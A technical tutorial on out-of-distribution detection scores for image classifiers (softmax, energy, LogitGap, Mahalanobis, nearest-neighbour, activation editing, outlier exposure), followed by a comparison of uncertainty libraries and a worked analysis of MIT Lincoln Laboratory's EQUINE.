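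The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor needed was 8.1. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

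### Scores from the logits

The maximum logit is the simplest alternative to softmax. Inputs like the training data tend to have a high one, so its negative can be used as an outlier score. The energy score uses all the logits:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. The sum's logarithm, known as log-sum-exp, is always slightly larger than the maximum logit. Energy rises as an input looks less like the training data, but many libraries return its negative, so it is worth checking the sign.

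Energy can separate inputs that have the same softmax confidence. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) give the same softmax probabilities, with a maximum of 0.94, but their log-sum-exp values are 4.07 and 14.07, so energy ranks the first input as much more of an outlier. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image had a confidence of 1.0 and a log-sum-exp value of 11.19, while a photograph of a house number had a confidence of 0.99 and a log-sum-exp value of 7.11.

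Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training examples because it raises the logit of the right class. But the training loss depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not the loss, so training does not directly control the overall level of the logits, which energy keeps and softmax discards. Energy can also fail the way confidence does. In the example with α, log-sum-exp rises from 11 to 21 as the input moves away, so the input looks more and more normal.

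Test results are mixed too. Liu and colleagues compared the softmax and energy scores on six sets of outliers, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. Energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, though the AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested a different network trained on CIFAR-10 and found the opposite, with an average FPR95 of 37% for softmax and 48% for energy. The choice of outliers does not fully explain the reversal, because the results also conflict on house numbers, which both papers tested. Energy improved the FPR95 on these from 48% to 36% in the first paper and worsened it from 26% to 35% in the second.

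Liang and colleagues propose a score called LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and the next ones:

LogitGap = (1 / (N − 1)) Σⱼ (z₁ − zⱼ), for j = 2 to N

where z₁ is the largest logit, z₂ the second largest, and so on. A small gap suggests an outlier. The idea is that outliers tend to have a lower top logit and higher logits for the other classes. The lowest logits are mostly noise, so N is usually about 20% of the number of classes.

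With N = 3, LogitGap is 3.5 for both (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10). Like softmax, it ignores a shift common to all the logits, yet it did better than energy in both of these tests:

| Score | FPR95, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CLIP on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 37.2% | 78.8% |
| Maximum logit | 48.2% | 77.5% |
| Energy | 48.3% | 81.6% |
| LogitGap | 34.9% | 75.2% |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. LogitGap came first on both, but it still accepted three quarters of the outliers in the CLIP test. The paper also proves that LogitGap does at least as well as softmax, but only if the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet, that means a temperature above 1,998. At such temperatures, softmax ranks inputs by almost the same gap as LogitGap, so the theorem has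 little relevance to ordinary use.

### Distances between features

Feature-based scores compare an input's features with those of the training examples. They are high for the inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem, at least if they use raw distances. The network calculates the logits from the features, so the gap between logits can grow without limit only if the features also move without limit away from those of the training examples.

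The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features are from the average of a class, in units of the usual spread:

D_c(f) = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The formula gives the squared distance from f to μ_c, and the outlier score is the smallest squared distance over all the classes. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and adds the results. For example, if a class has average (0, 0) and variances 4 and 1, the point (2, 2) has a squared distance of 4/4 + 4/1 = 5. The second feature contributes more because its variance is smaller, which makes a difference of 2 more unusual.

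The developer has to store one average per class and the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. All classes share one Σ because a single class usually has too few examples to estimate a separate one, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. For example, ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class.

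The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance:

R_c(f) = D_c(f) − D₀(f)

where D₀ is the distance under a background fit, which treats all the training data as one group. If the background in the example also has its average at (0, 0), but variances of 16 and 4, the point (2, 2) has a background distance of 4/16 + 4/4 = 1.25. The relative distance is 5 − 1.25 = 3.75.

Subtracting the background removes the effect of features that do not separate the classes. Suppose a third feature measures brightness, with a variance of 1 both within the class and in the background. If the input has a brightness of 3, both distances rise by 9 and the relative distance stays at 3.75. This can help detect near outliers, whose small differences from the known classes would otherwise be hidden by irrelevant ones. But an input that is unusual only in brightness no longer gets a high outlier score.

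*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compares the two distances on five networks. The relative version had a lower FPR95 on four of them, with the largest improvement on CIFAR-10, from 69.5% to 52.5%. On the fifth, ResNet-50, its FPR95 was higher, at 62.5% compared with 49.5%.

Both distances assume that each class forms one cloud around its average. Suppose the training photographs of dogs form two tight clusters, one of puppies at (−3, 0) and one of adult dogs at (3, 0). A point at (0, 0) is exactly at the class average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, although no training example is near it. The k-nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem:

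S(f) = ‖f − f₍ₖ₎‖

where f₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training example. At (0, 0) it would be about 3. The cost is that the developer has to store the features of every training example and search them for each new input.

Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding problems in datasets, averages the distances to an example's 10 nearest neighbours by default. When there are more than three features, it measures the angle between feature vectors instead of the straight-line distance. It divides the average distance d by the median m for the dataset and returns exp(−d/m), so outliers get low scores. An example at the median distance gets 0.37, and one four times as far away gets 0.02. The scores lie between 0 and 1 but are not probabilities.

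ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. The developer first finds the main directions in which the training features vary. ViM then measures how much of a new input's feature vector lies outside those directions:

S(f) = α‖f⊥‖ − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where f⊥ is the part outside the main directions and α is a scaling factor estimated from the training data. If the training features vary mainly along the first axis, the point (2, 2) has a leftover part of length 2. With α = 1.5 and logits of (4, 1, 0), its score is 3 − 4.07 = −1.07. The point (2, 0) with the same logits would score −4.07, so ViM can separate two inputs that have identical logits. The developer has to store α and the main directions.

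CORE, which Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) introduce in the paper of the same name, also uses a leftover part, but looks at its direction instead of its length. The final layer has a weight vector for each class, and the logit depends only on the part of the features that points along that vector. CORE removes this part for the predicted class and compares what is left with the average leftover direction of that class's training examples. Suppose the weight vector for dog is (1, 0) and the leftover part of real dogs usually points along (0, 1). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) get the same dog logit, but only the first has a leftover part that points the right way. CORE measures this agreement as the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

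S(f) = standardised log-sum-exp + standardised cosine

Standardising means subtracting the average over the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. The sum is high for normal inputs, so its negative is the outlier score.

Yang and colleagues tested five combinations of network and dataset. The average AUROC was 0.806 for energy alone, 0.813 for the cosine alone and 0.849 for the two together. The cosine is less useful for outliers that closely resemble the known classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with outliers from CIFAR-10, adding the cosine to energy lowered the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.774.

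The leftover part does not affect the logit of the predicted class, but it can affect the logits of the other classes. The paper's description of it as everything the classifier discards is therefore too strong.

### Editing the activations

Another family of methods changes the features and recalculates the logits from them, usually to get a better energy score. In this literature the individual features are called activations.

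ReAct limits each activation to a maximum value b:

ãⱼ = min(aⱼ, b)

where aⱼ is the original activation and b is a high percentile of the activations on training data. The reasoning is that outliers often cause a few abnormally large activations. If one activation is 9 and b is 2, ReAct reduces it to 2. If that activation has a weight of 1 for dog, the dog logit falls by 7 and the input's energy rises.

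ASH, short for activation shaping, sets most of the smaller activations to zero. One version, ASH-S, also enlarges the remaining ones. SCALE enlarges all the activations and removes none:

ãⱼ = aⱼ exp(r), where r = Q / Qₚ

SCALE multiplies every activation by exp(r), where r = Q/Qₚ, Q is the sum of all the activations, and Qₚ is the sum of those above the p-th percentile. For example, if the activations are (4, 2, 1, 1) and the top two are above the percentile, r is 8/6 and SCALE multiplies all four by about 3.8. ASH-S multiplies the 4 and the 2 by the same factor but sets the two 1s to zero.

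SCALE's theory assumes that normal inputs have a higher ratio of average activation to standard deviation than outliers do. Guglielmo and Masana tested this on four standard combinations of network and dataset and found it false for three. Their method, RAS (ranked activation shift), does not rely on this assumption. The developer sorts the activations of each training example by size and averages the sorted lists. For a new input, RAS replaces the largest activation with the average largest one, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. For example, if the averages are (5, 2, 1), the activations (9, 0, 3) become (5, 1, 2).

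After this step, every input has the same set of activation values, and only their order differs. RAS reduced the FPR95 of the energy score on CIFAR-10 from 48% to 40%, even though it removes differences in the overall size of the activations, which energy might be expected to rely on. Guglielmo and Masana attribute the improvement mainly to a narrower spread of scores among normal inputs and among outliers. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation for normal inputs fell from 1.51 to 0.84, which more than made up for the smaller gap between the average scores of normal inputs and outliers.

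Editing the activations can change the predicted class. RAS changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. A developer can avoid any change by predicting the class from the original activations and using the edited ones only for the outlier score.

### How the scores depend on the architecture

Yang and colleagues compared 17 scores on the same networks. The table shows the AUROC of ten of these scores, averaged over eight sets of outliers. ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are transformers, and the other two networks are convolutional.

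| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.782 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| ViM | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.896 |
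| ReAct | 0.804 | 0.862 | 0.818 | 0.867 |
| ASH | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 |
| SCALE | 0.814 | 0.867 | 0.710 | 0.850 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

ASH has the largest drop. On ViT-B/16 its AUROC is well below 0.5, so it usually ranks an outlier as more normal than a normal input. This happens because ASH and SCALE were designed for networks that apply ReLU just before the final layer, which makes every activation there zero or positive. Transformers and many recent convolutional networks also produce negative activations there. Guglielmo and Masana list ten high-scoring ImageNet models, and eight of them can have negative activations in this layer. If the activations are (4, 2, −5, −5), Q is −4 and r is −0.67, so SCALE multiplies everything by 0.51 and shrinks the activations it should enlarge.

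Their own tests include ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with negative activations. These are the AUROC values on ImageNet:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.840 | 0.594 | 0.724 |
| ReAct | 0.872 | 0.809 | 0.791 |
| ASH-S | 0.897 | 0.269 | 0.227 |
| SCALE | 0.904 | 0.652 | 0.686 |
| RAS | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.815 |

RAS avoids the failures of ASH and SCALE because sorting works equally well with negative numbers. It had the best FPR95 in seven of eight tests but the highest AUROC in only five, although the paper presents it as the best method in seven. On ResNet-50, where activations cannot be negative, SCALE is clearly better.

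On ConvNeXt, the energy score, which is computed from logits, is only slightly better than guessing. Yang and colleagues describe scores based on logits as the most consistent across architectures, but they did not test ConvNeXt.

Distances between features fail for other reasons. The Mahalanobis distance depends on a covariance matrix that is hard to estimate when there are many features. It also depends on the length of the feature vector, which can vary for reasons unrelated to outliers. Dividing every feature vector by its length before fitting the distance (the "normalised" row in the first table) raised the AUROC in every column, by 0.19 on ResNet-50. However, the score is then no longer guaranteed to grow as an input moves away from the training data, because it depends only on the direction of the feature vector.

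Hubness can distort nearest-neighbour distances. In spaces with many dimensions, a few training examples can become the nearest neighbours of very many other points, so outliers seem closer to the training data than they are. Performance also depends on how much training data is stored. The AUROC of 0.448 on ViT-B/16 comes from a test that stored only 1% of the training images. It was 0.370 with 10% and 0.778 with all of them. CORE needs only an average direction per class, and its AUROC on the same network changed from 0.843 to 0.851.

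### Training with example outliers

A developer who can retrain the network can also teach it to respond differently to outliers. Outlier exposure adds a second collection of images to the training data and a second term to the loss:

loss = usual loss on normal inputs + λ · average of −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ on outliers

where λ sets the weight of the new term. The new term is smallest when all K classes get the same probability, so the network learns to give flat predictions on outliers.

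Liu and colleagues train the energy instead. Their extra term is

average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² on normal inputs + average of max(0, m_out − E(x))² on outliers

The term penalises normal inputs with an energy above m_in and outliers with an energy below m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, a normal input with an energy of −20 adds 9 to the penalty, and so does an outlier with an energy of −8. The paper seems to swap the ranges for the two limits, because m_in must be lower than m_out for the term to open a gap between the energies of normal inputs and outliers.

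Liu and colleagues used a large collection of small web images as the outliers, leaving out any that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 33% for the energy score without retraining, 8.5% for outlier exposure and 3.3% for energy training.

Results like these depend on how well the training outliers represent the ones that turn up later. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liang and colleagues, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 1% on house numbers but 36% on CIFAR-100. On handwritten digits its FPR95 was 26%, slightly worse than the 24% for an ordinary network with softmax. A related method that mixes outliers with normal images did worse on average than ordinary softmax.

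Hein and colleagues used random noise as the outliers, which doesn't have to be collected. They also altered each noise image during training to make the network as confident as possible, so that it would learn from the hardest cases. The classification error on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same, while the average confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10. On house numbers it fell from 0.80 to 0.26. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble those in CIFAR-10, it remained at 0.76. Training on noise therefore seems to reduce confidence on far outliers but not on near ones.

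The theorem also applies to networks trained this way. Scaling up noise images still produced a confidence of 99.9%, though the median scaling factor needed for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

### Models of the training data

A generative density model learns the probability density p(x) of the training inputs, without labels. Its outlier score is −ln p(x), so an input with a low density gets a high score. However, these models can assign some outliers a higher density than the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the models' sensitivity to low-level statistics. An image whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours may get a high density, whatever it shows.

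Even a perfect model can assign a high density to an outlier. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The image with the highest density is plain grey, with every pixel at 0. Its log density is about 500 higher than that of a typical image from this process, but the process would practically never produce it. Typicality tests therefore flag inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low.

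DISC, a method by Jaziri and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, which is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. It adds different amounts of noise to an input, removes the noise with the model, and compares each result with the original using several similarity measures. Some of these measures are sensitive to structure, and others to how similar two images look to people. This produces a list of numbers instead of a single score, which a second classifier can use to identify the type of outlier. DISC takes far more computation than a score from one pass through a network.

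The paper also proves that almost any single score will miss some distributions of outliers, because it gives some different inputs the same value. In the earlier example, (2, 2) and (−2, 2) both have a squared distance of 5, although one may be common in the training data and the other impossible. One can therefore construct a distribution of outliers whose scores follow exactly the same pattern as those of the training data, so no threshold on that score will detect it. By the same argument, a single score can't always distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift.

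### Tuning on outlier examples

Some methods have settings that developers normally choose by testing them on known outliers. The storage figures below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at four bytes per number.

| Method | What to store | Tuning on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, energy | Nothing | None |
| LogitGap | N | Optional, with artificial outliers |
| Mahalanobis | Class averages and one matrix, 25 MB | None for one layer |
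| Relative Mahalanobis | The same plus the background fit, 42 MB | None for one layer |
| k-nearest neighbours | All training features, about 10 GB | Sometimes, to choose k |
| ViM | Main directions and α, up to 17 MB | Sometimes, to choose the number of directions |
| CORE | One direction per class, 8 MB | None |
| ReAct, ASH, SCALE | One threshold or percentile | Usually |
| RAS | One list of averages, 8 KB | None |
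| Outlier exposure | A retrained network | Needs outliers for training |

The original Mahalanobis method, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), needs more tuning than the single-layer version. It shifts the input slightly towards the nearest class and then calculates a distance at every layer. A small classifier combines the distances, and it must be trained on examples of both normal inputs and outliers.

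Tuning on outliers assumes that future outliers will resemble the ones used for tuning, so published results can look better than what users will get. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reported an FPR95 of 4.3% for a method that raises the softmax temperature and slightly changes each input to increase confidence. Hein and colleagues point out that the paper used different settings for each set of test outliers. In the later CIFAR-10 comparison by Liang and colleagues, the same method had an average FPR95 of 64%, worse than the 37% for plain softmax. Guglielmo and Masana also gave ReAct, ASH and SCALE their best settings, so the failures on ConvNeXt and ViT are not due to poor tuning.

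When real outliers are unavailable, artificial ones can be used instead. To choose N for LogitGap, Liang and colleagues imitate outliers by blending the features of at most 100 normal examples and adding noise. This assumes that real outliers differ from normal inputs in a similar way to the artificial ones. In their ImageNet test, choosing N this way reduced the FPR95 only from 75.2% to 74.9%.

For a network whose activations can be negative, RAS, CORE or the normalised Mahalanobis distance is a better choice than ASH or SCALE, based on the results above. None of the three needs outliers for tuning, but a developer still needs some to check the score, because scores on normal data look ordinary even when the method ranks outliers as normal.

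## Choosing a library, with EQUINE as a worked example

Open-source libraries implement most of these scores, so developers rarely have to program them. The libraries differ in the software framework they support, the scores they return, and whether they require retraining the model. EQUINE, a library from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, returns both a confidence score and an outlier score from a single call, and its method is simple enough to follow from input to output. But nearly all the published evidence about it comes from its developers, and some of that evidence is weaker than it first appears.

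### Ten libraries

PyTorch and JAX are frameworks for building and training neural networks. Lightning automates the training of PyTorch models, and Flax is a neural network library for JAX. "Depends on the method" in the table means the library contains both post-hoc methods, such as temperature scaling, and methods that change how the network is trained.

| Library | Works with | Scores | Retraining |
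|---|---|---|---|
| EQUINE | PyTorch | Both | A short training run |
| scio | Trained neural networks | Confidence | No |
| Torch-Uncertainty | PyTorch with Lightning | Both | Depends on the method |
| Lightning UQ Box | PyTorch with Lightning | Confidence, plus an outlier score from methods such as SNGP | Depends on the method |
| Fortuna | JAX | Both | Not for its outlier score |
| probly | PyTorch, scikit-learn, Flax | Both | Depends on the method |
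| cleanlab | Any framework that can export features or probabilities | Outlier | No |
| OpenOOD | PyTorch | Outlier | Depends on the method |
| TorchCP | PyTorch | Neither | No |
| MAPIE | Models outside PyTorch | Neither | No |

TorchCP and MAPIE implement conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a score. The set contains the right label at a rate the developer chooses, as long as new data resemble the calibration data. The set might be "cat or dog" for an unclear photograph and just "dog" for a clear one.

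Fortuna has both confidence scores and outlier scores because it combines several kinds of method. Lafage and colleagues describe it as a library for conformal and Bayesian methods, and AWS's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.mahalanobis* contains a Mahalanobis outlier score.

Libraries use the names of scores inconsistently. Thales' *Welcome to scio's documentation!* refers to "confidence scores" for trained networks, and a user should check whether a particular score is a probability or only ranks inputs. EQUINE's description refers to an in-distribution score, but its software returns the reverse, a score that is close to 1 for outliers. In Cleanlab's *outlier* module, low values mark outliers. A user can quickly find out which direction a library uses by scoring one obvious outlier and one ordinary input.

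Licences matter most for commercial products. MIT's EQUINE (*Establishing Quantified Uncertainty in Neural Networks*) has the permissive MIT licence, and its page on the Python package index lists version 0.1.8, from May 2026. Torch-Uncertainty has the Apache 2.0 licence, which is also permissive, and had reached version 0.7.0 by 2025. Cleanlab released version 2.6.4 of its library under the GNU Affero General Public License, which requires anyone who modifies the software and offers it over a network to offer users the source code too. Cleanlab has since released version 2.7.0, so its current terms are worth checking, as are those of the other seven libraries. Their last release dates are also worth checking, because academic software often stops receiving updates when its developers move on.

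### Narrowing the choice

Whether the model can be retrained narrows the options most, so it makes sense to settle this first. If it can't, scio, cleanlab, TorchCP, MAPIE and the post-hoc methods in the larger libraries all work with trained models, though some need access to the inside of the network. Cleanlab can work from predicted probabilities alone, which helps when a model runs on someone else's server and returns only those. However, an outlier score computed from probabilities has the weaknesses of softmax described earlier.

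The model's framework narrows the list further. For JAX models, the candidates are Fortuna and probly. Probly also accepts scikit-learn models. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (*probly*, 2026) present this range as its main advantage over single-framework libraries. The library loads only the code each model needs, so a scikit-learn user doesn't have to install PyTorch. For TensorFlow, Lafage and colleagues list two other libraries, Uncertainty Baselines and NeuralUQ.

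The developer must then decide which scores the application needs. If every input comes from a controlled source, such as a fixed camera on a production line, a calibrated confidence score may be enough. Torch-Uncertainty and Lightning UQ Box both include temperature scaling for calibration. For finding odd examples in a dataset, cleanlab is enough. Applications that accept inputs from the public usually need both a confidence score and an outlier score. EQUINE returns the two together, while Torch-Uncertainty offers a choice of outlier scores, including the maximum logit and entropy.

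The last choice is whether to compare methods for research or run one in production. Torch-Uncertainty is strong for research. It has 27 ready-made datasets and 26 measures of performance, compared with nine measures in Lightning UQ Box. For image outliers, it splits validation and test data the same way as OpenOOD, which makes results easier to compare. It can also combine methods, for example in an ensemble of Laplace approximations. During training, it saves a separate copy of the network at the point where each measure was best, because the most accurate version is often not the best calibrated.

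These counts come from Torch-Uncertainty's own developers, who also call Lightning UQ Box "more rigid". Lightning UQ Box has methods that Torch-Uncertainty lacks, including SNGP. Lafage and colleagues left out Gaussian processes because these are hard to scale to larger models.

Production systems need stability more than a wide choice of methods. Each extra dependency can break when another package changes, which favours small libraries such as EQUINE, whose page lists few requirements beyond PyTorch. But a version number as low as EQUINE's 0.1.8 usually means the interface may still change.

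### A study of whether such tools run

A published method is useful to a developer only if its code works on models other than the one in the paper. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tested this for three research tools that try to detect a network's wrong answers while it is in use. None of them belongs to the ten libraries above, but they use related ideas:

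- SelfChecker estimates how each class's training examples are distributed in each layer. It raises an alarm if most layers point to a different class from the network's answer.
- DeepInfer works backwards from the output to conditions that a trustworthy input should meet, and counts how many of them a new input breaks.
- Prophecy trains decision trees on the values of the neurons to separate right answers from wrong ones.

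The study first reran SelfChecker and DeepInfer on the data their developers had published. Prophecy had no earlier results for this task to reproduce. SelfChecker's results nearly matched the published ones, but its developers had released only one model. On that model, SelfChecker caught 64% of the wrong answers and raised false alarms on 3% of the right ones.

DeepInfer came with 29 models for tables of data, such as bank customers and house prices. Its published results could be reproduced for the eight models that predict house prices and diabetes, but not for the other 21. For the bank models, even the number of correct predictions differed from the published number. Part of the code for some models had been removed from the published scripts, and other scripts read in precomputed values. A second set of DeepInfer's results could not be reproduced reliably, partly because two model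 files had been swapped.

Pinconschi and colleagues then tried DeepInfer on images and SelfChecker on tables. DeepInfer crashed because it could not handle the images' dimensions or a softmax layer. SelfChecker crashed during its density estimate, and ran only after the researchers changed the calculation to keep a covariance matrix invertible. Prophecy ran on both images and tables without changes.

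The study compared how well the repaired tools detected wrong answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. On the tabular models, DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31.

These averages are hard to trust. A tool either catches or misses each wrong answer, so the two counts should add up to the classifier's number of wrong answers. For the first bank model, the study reports that DeepInfer caught 597 and missed 51, or 648 in total, but the classifier made only 202 mistakes. The study's counts of correct DeepInfer verdicts add up to 856, exactly the number of answers the classifier got right. The same match occurs for all 30 models in the comparison, so the counts probably describe the classifier's own predictions, not DeepInfer's verdicts. The crashes and mismatched results are therefore better evidence than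 the ranking.

There are some signs of improvement since 2024. Torch-Uncertainty's automatic tests run about 98% of its code and include its tutorials, so they should catch a change that breaks a published example before release. But Hofman and colleagues, who are arguing for their own library, still describe scattered code, undocumented settings and "questionable reproducibility", though they offer no new count of which tools run. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 study on the general libraries in the table, so a developer should expect to spend some time checking that a library reproduces its own examples.

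### How EQUINE computes its scores

EQUINE's main version uses a prototype network. In place of a final layer of weights, such a network stores one point per class, called a prototype, which is the average feature vector of a few labelled examples. It classifies a new input by comparing the distances from its features to the prototypes:

P(class k) = exp(−dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

where dₖ is the distance to the prototype of class k. This is softmax with negative distances in place of logits. If a photograph is at a distance of 1 from the dog prototype and 3 from the cat prototype, the confidence in "dog" is 0.88.

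The network has to learn features that place members of the same class close together. EQUINE trains it in short rounds called episodes. In each episode, EQUINE draws a few labelled examples of every class, averages their features to get temporary prototypes, and uses these to classify a second batch of examples. It then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct classes. A developer can start from an existing network by removing its last layer and training the rest this way. With prototypes, a developer can also add a class later by averaging the features of a few examples, with no further training.

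As with logits, only the differences between distances affect the confidence, so distances of 10 and 12 also give "dog" a confidence of 0.88, although the photograph is now far from both classes. EQUINE therefore needs a separate outlier score. Jorgensen, Holodnak and colleagues (2022) developed the one it uses in *Extensible Machine Learning for Encrypted Network Traffic Application Labeling via Uncertainty Quantification*. The score starts from the relative Mahalanobis distance between the input and its predicted class. They calculate this distance with a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the matrix inverse that exists even when the covariance matrix has no true inverse. This avoids the kind of error that stopped SelfChecker on tables.

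A raw distance is hard to interpret, since a value of 3.5 might be ordinary for one class and extreme for another. EQUINE sets aside some normal examples that it didn't train on and records their distances, separately for each class. It then places a small bell curve at each distance and averages the curves, which produces a smooth picture of how the distances are distributed. Statisticians call this a kernel density estimate. The outlier score is the area under the estimate to the left of the new input's distance:

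S(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ Φ((r − rᵢ) / h)

Here r is the new distance, r₁ to rₙ are the recorded distances, h is the width of the bell curves, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. S is a slightly smoothed version of the share of normal examples that lie closer to their class than the new input does.

Suppose five set-aside dogs have distances of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and h is 0.5. An input at distance 3.5 gets an outlier score of 0.80, which matches the fraction of dogs that are closer (four out of five). An input at 4.5 gets 0.97, and one at 6 gets 1.00.

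By construction, about half of normal inputs score above 0.5 and about 5% score above 0.95, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the input has a 95% chance of being an outlier. A developer can set a threshold by choosing the share of normal inputs to flag, without collecting any outliers. That share is only accurate if new inputs resemble the set-aside examples.

The score also has a ceiling. Inputs at distances of 6 and 60 both get 1.00, so ranking outliers by severity requires the raw distance. High scores are also unreliable when few examples are available. In one experiment, Jorgensen and colleagues had 19 training examples of internet phone calls and held back a fifth of the training data for the density estimate. The estimate therefore used about four phone-call examples, too few to show where the most distant 5% begin.

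### The output and the two sliders

Li, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *ScatterUQ*, describe a web application that displays EQUINE's results. It receives a record for each input, and their example is a picture of a boot:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| class_confidence_scores | Ankle Boot 0.94, Sneaker 0.04, and so on | One probability per class |
| outlier_score | 0.24 | Share of normal examples that lie closer |
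| embeddings | 0.02, −0.28, 0.70, and so on | The input's features |

The record can also include a link to the original input. In Python, EQUINE's *predict* function returns the two kinds of score as *classes* and *ood_scores*.

ScatterUQ has two sliders that sort inputs into three cases. One sets the highest outlier score the user will tolerate, and the other sets the lowest confidence the user will accept. With the sliders at 0.95 and 0.7, the cases are:

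| Outlier score | Highest class confidence | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | Any | Out of distribution |
| 0.95 or below | Below 0.7 | Class confusion |
| 0.95 or below | 0.7 or above | High confidence |

The boot is a high-confidence case. A garment with 0.50 for "shirt" and 0.48 for "T-shirt" is a case of class confusion if its outlier score is low. ScatterUQ replaces the label with "other" for both class confusion and out-of-distribution inputs, but the user may need to handle them differently. Class confusion may require more training examples or clearer labels, while many out-of-distribution inputs of one kind may mean that the model needs a new class.

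The developers tested this by giving handwritten digits to a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The digits consistently got high outlier scores, but they also got a high probability of being sandals, perhaps because both have thin curves and loops. An application with only the confidence slider would have sorted many of these digits into the high-confidence case.

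For each input, ScatterUQ also plots the input in two dimensions with training examples from the nearest one or two classes, so that the user can see what the model is comparing it with. Reducing many features to two dimensions can distort distances. In tests of ScatterUQ, Li and colleagues found that plots of one input and one or two classes had less than half the distortion of a single plot of all ten classes made with the same method. They left tests with users for later work, so we don't yet know whether the plots help people make better decisions.

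### EQUINE's toy demonstration

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *EQUINE Protonet Toy Problem Example* applies the library to invented points on a plane. The points form five clusters of 400. Four of the clusters each have their own class, and the fifth, in the middle, has labels drawn at random from those four classes. Even a perfect classifier can get only a quarter of the middle cluster right, which limits accuracy to about 85%. The example trains a small ordinary network on 1,600 of the 2,000 points, wraps it in EQUINE, trains it for another 1,000 episodes, and tests both versions on the other 400 points. The extra training takes about three seconds.

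The example then adds 100 test points from a new cluster that neither version has seen. Finally, it gives EQUINE 30 examples of the new class and tests it again. The results were:

| Version and test data | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, known classes | 0.83 | 0.044 | 0.188 |
| EQUINE, known classes | 0.82 | 0.123 | 0.273 |
| Original network, with the unknown cluster | 0.67 | 0.204 | 0.519 |
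| EQUINE, with the unknown cluster | 0.66 | 0.269 | 0.579 |
| EQUINE, after examples of the new class | 0.86 | 0.059 | 0.182 |

Wrapping the network in EQUINE nearly tripled the calibration error of its confidence scores, even though the example turns on temperature scaling. That increase is too large to ignore. The fall in accuracy means little, because it is only about four points out of 400 in a single run. A developer who sees a similar rise in calibration error on a real model could keep a copy of the original network for the confidence score and use EQUINE only for the outlier score.

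The unknown cluster lowers accuracy by about the same amount for both versions, because neither can give the right answer for a class it doesn't have. EQUINE should be better at recognising those points as outliers. To show this, the example plots how well EQUINE's outlier score and the original network's confidence each separate right answers from wrong ones.

This comparison favours EQUINE in two ways. First, about 170 of EQUINE's 500 answers are wrong, and 100 of those come from the unknown cluster, so a score that detects outliers has an advantage. According to the example, adding more outliers would make the original network look as bad as one likes. Second, the original network is given no outlier score. A fairer test would compute a distance from the original network's features and compare it with EQUINE's to show whether the extra training helps.

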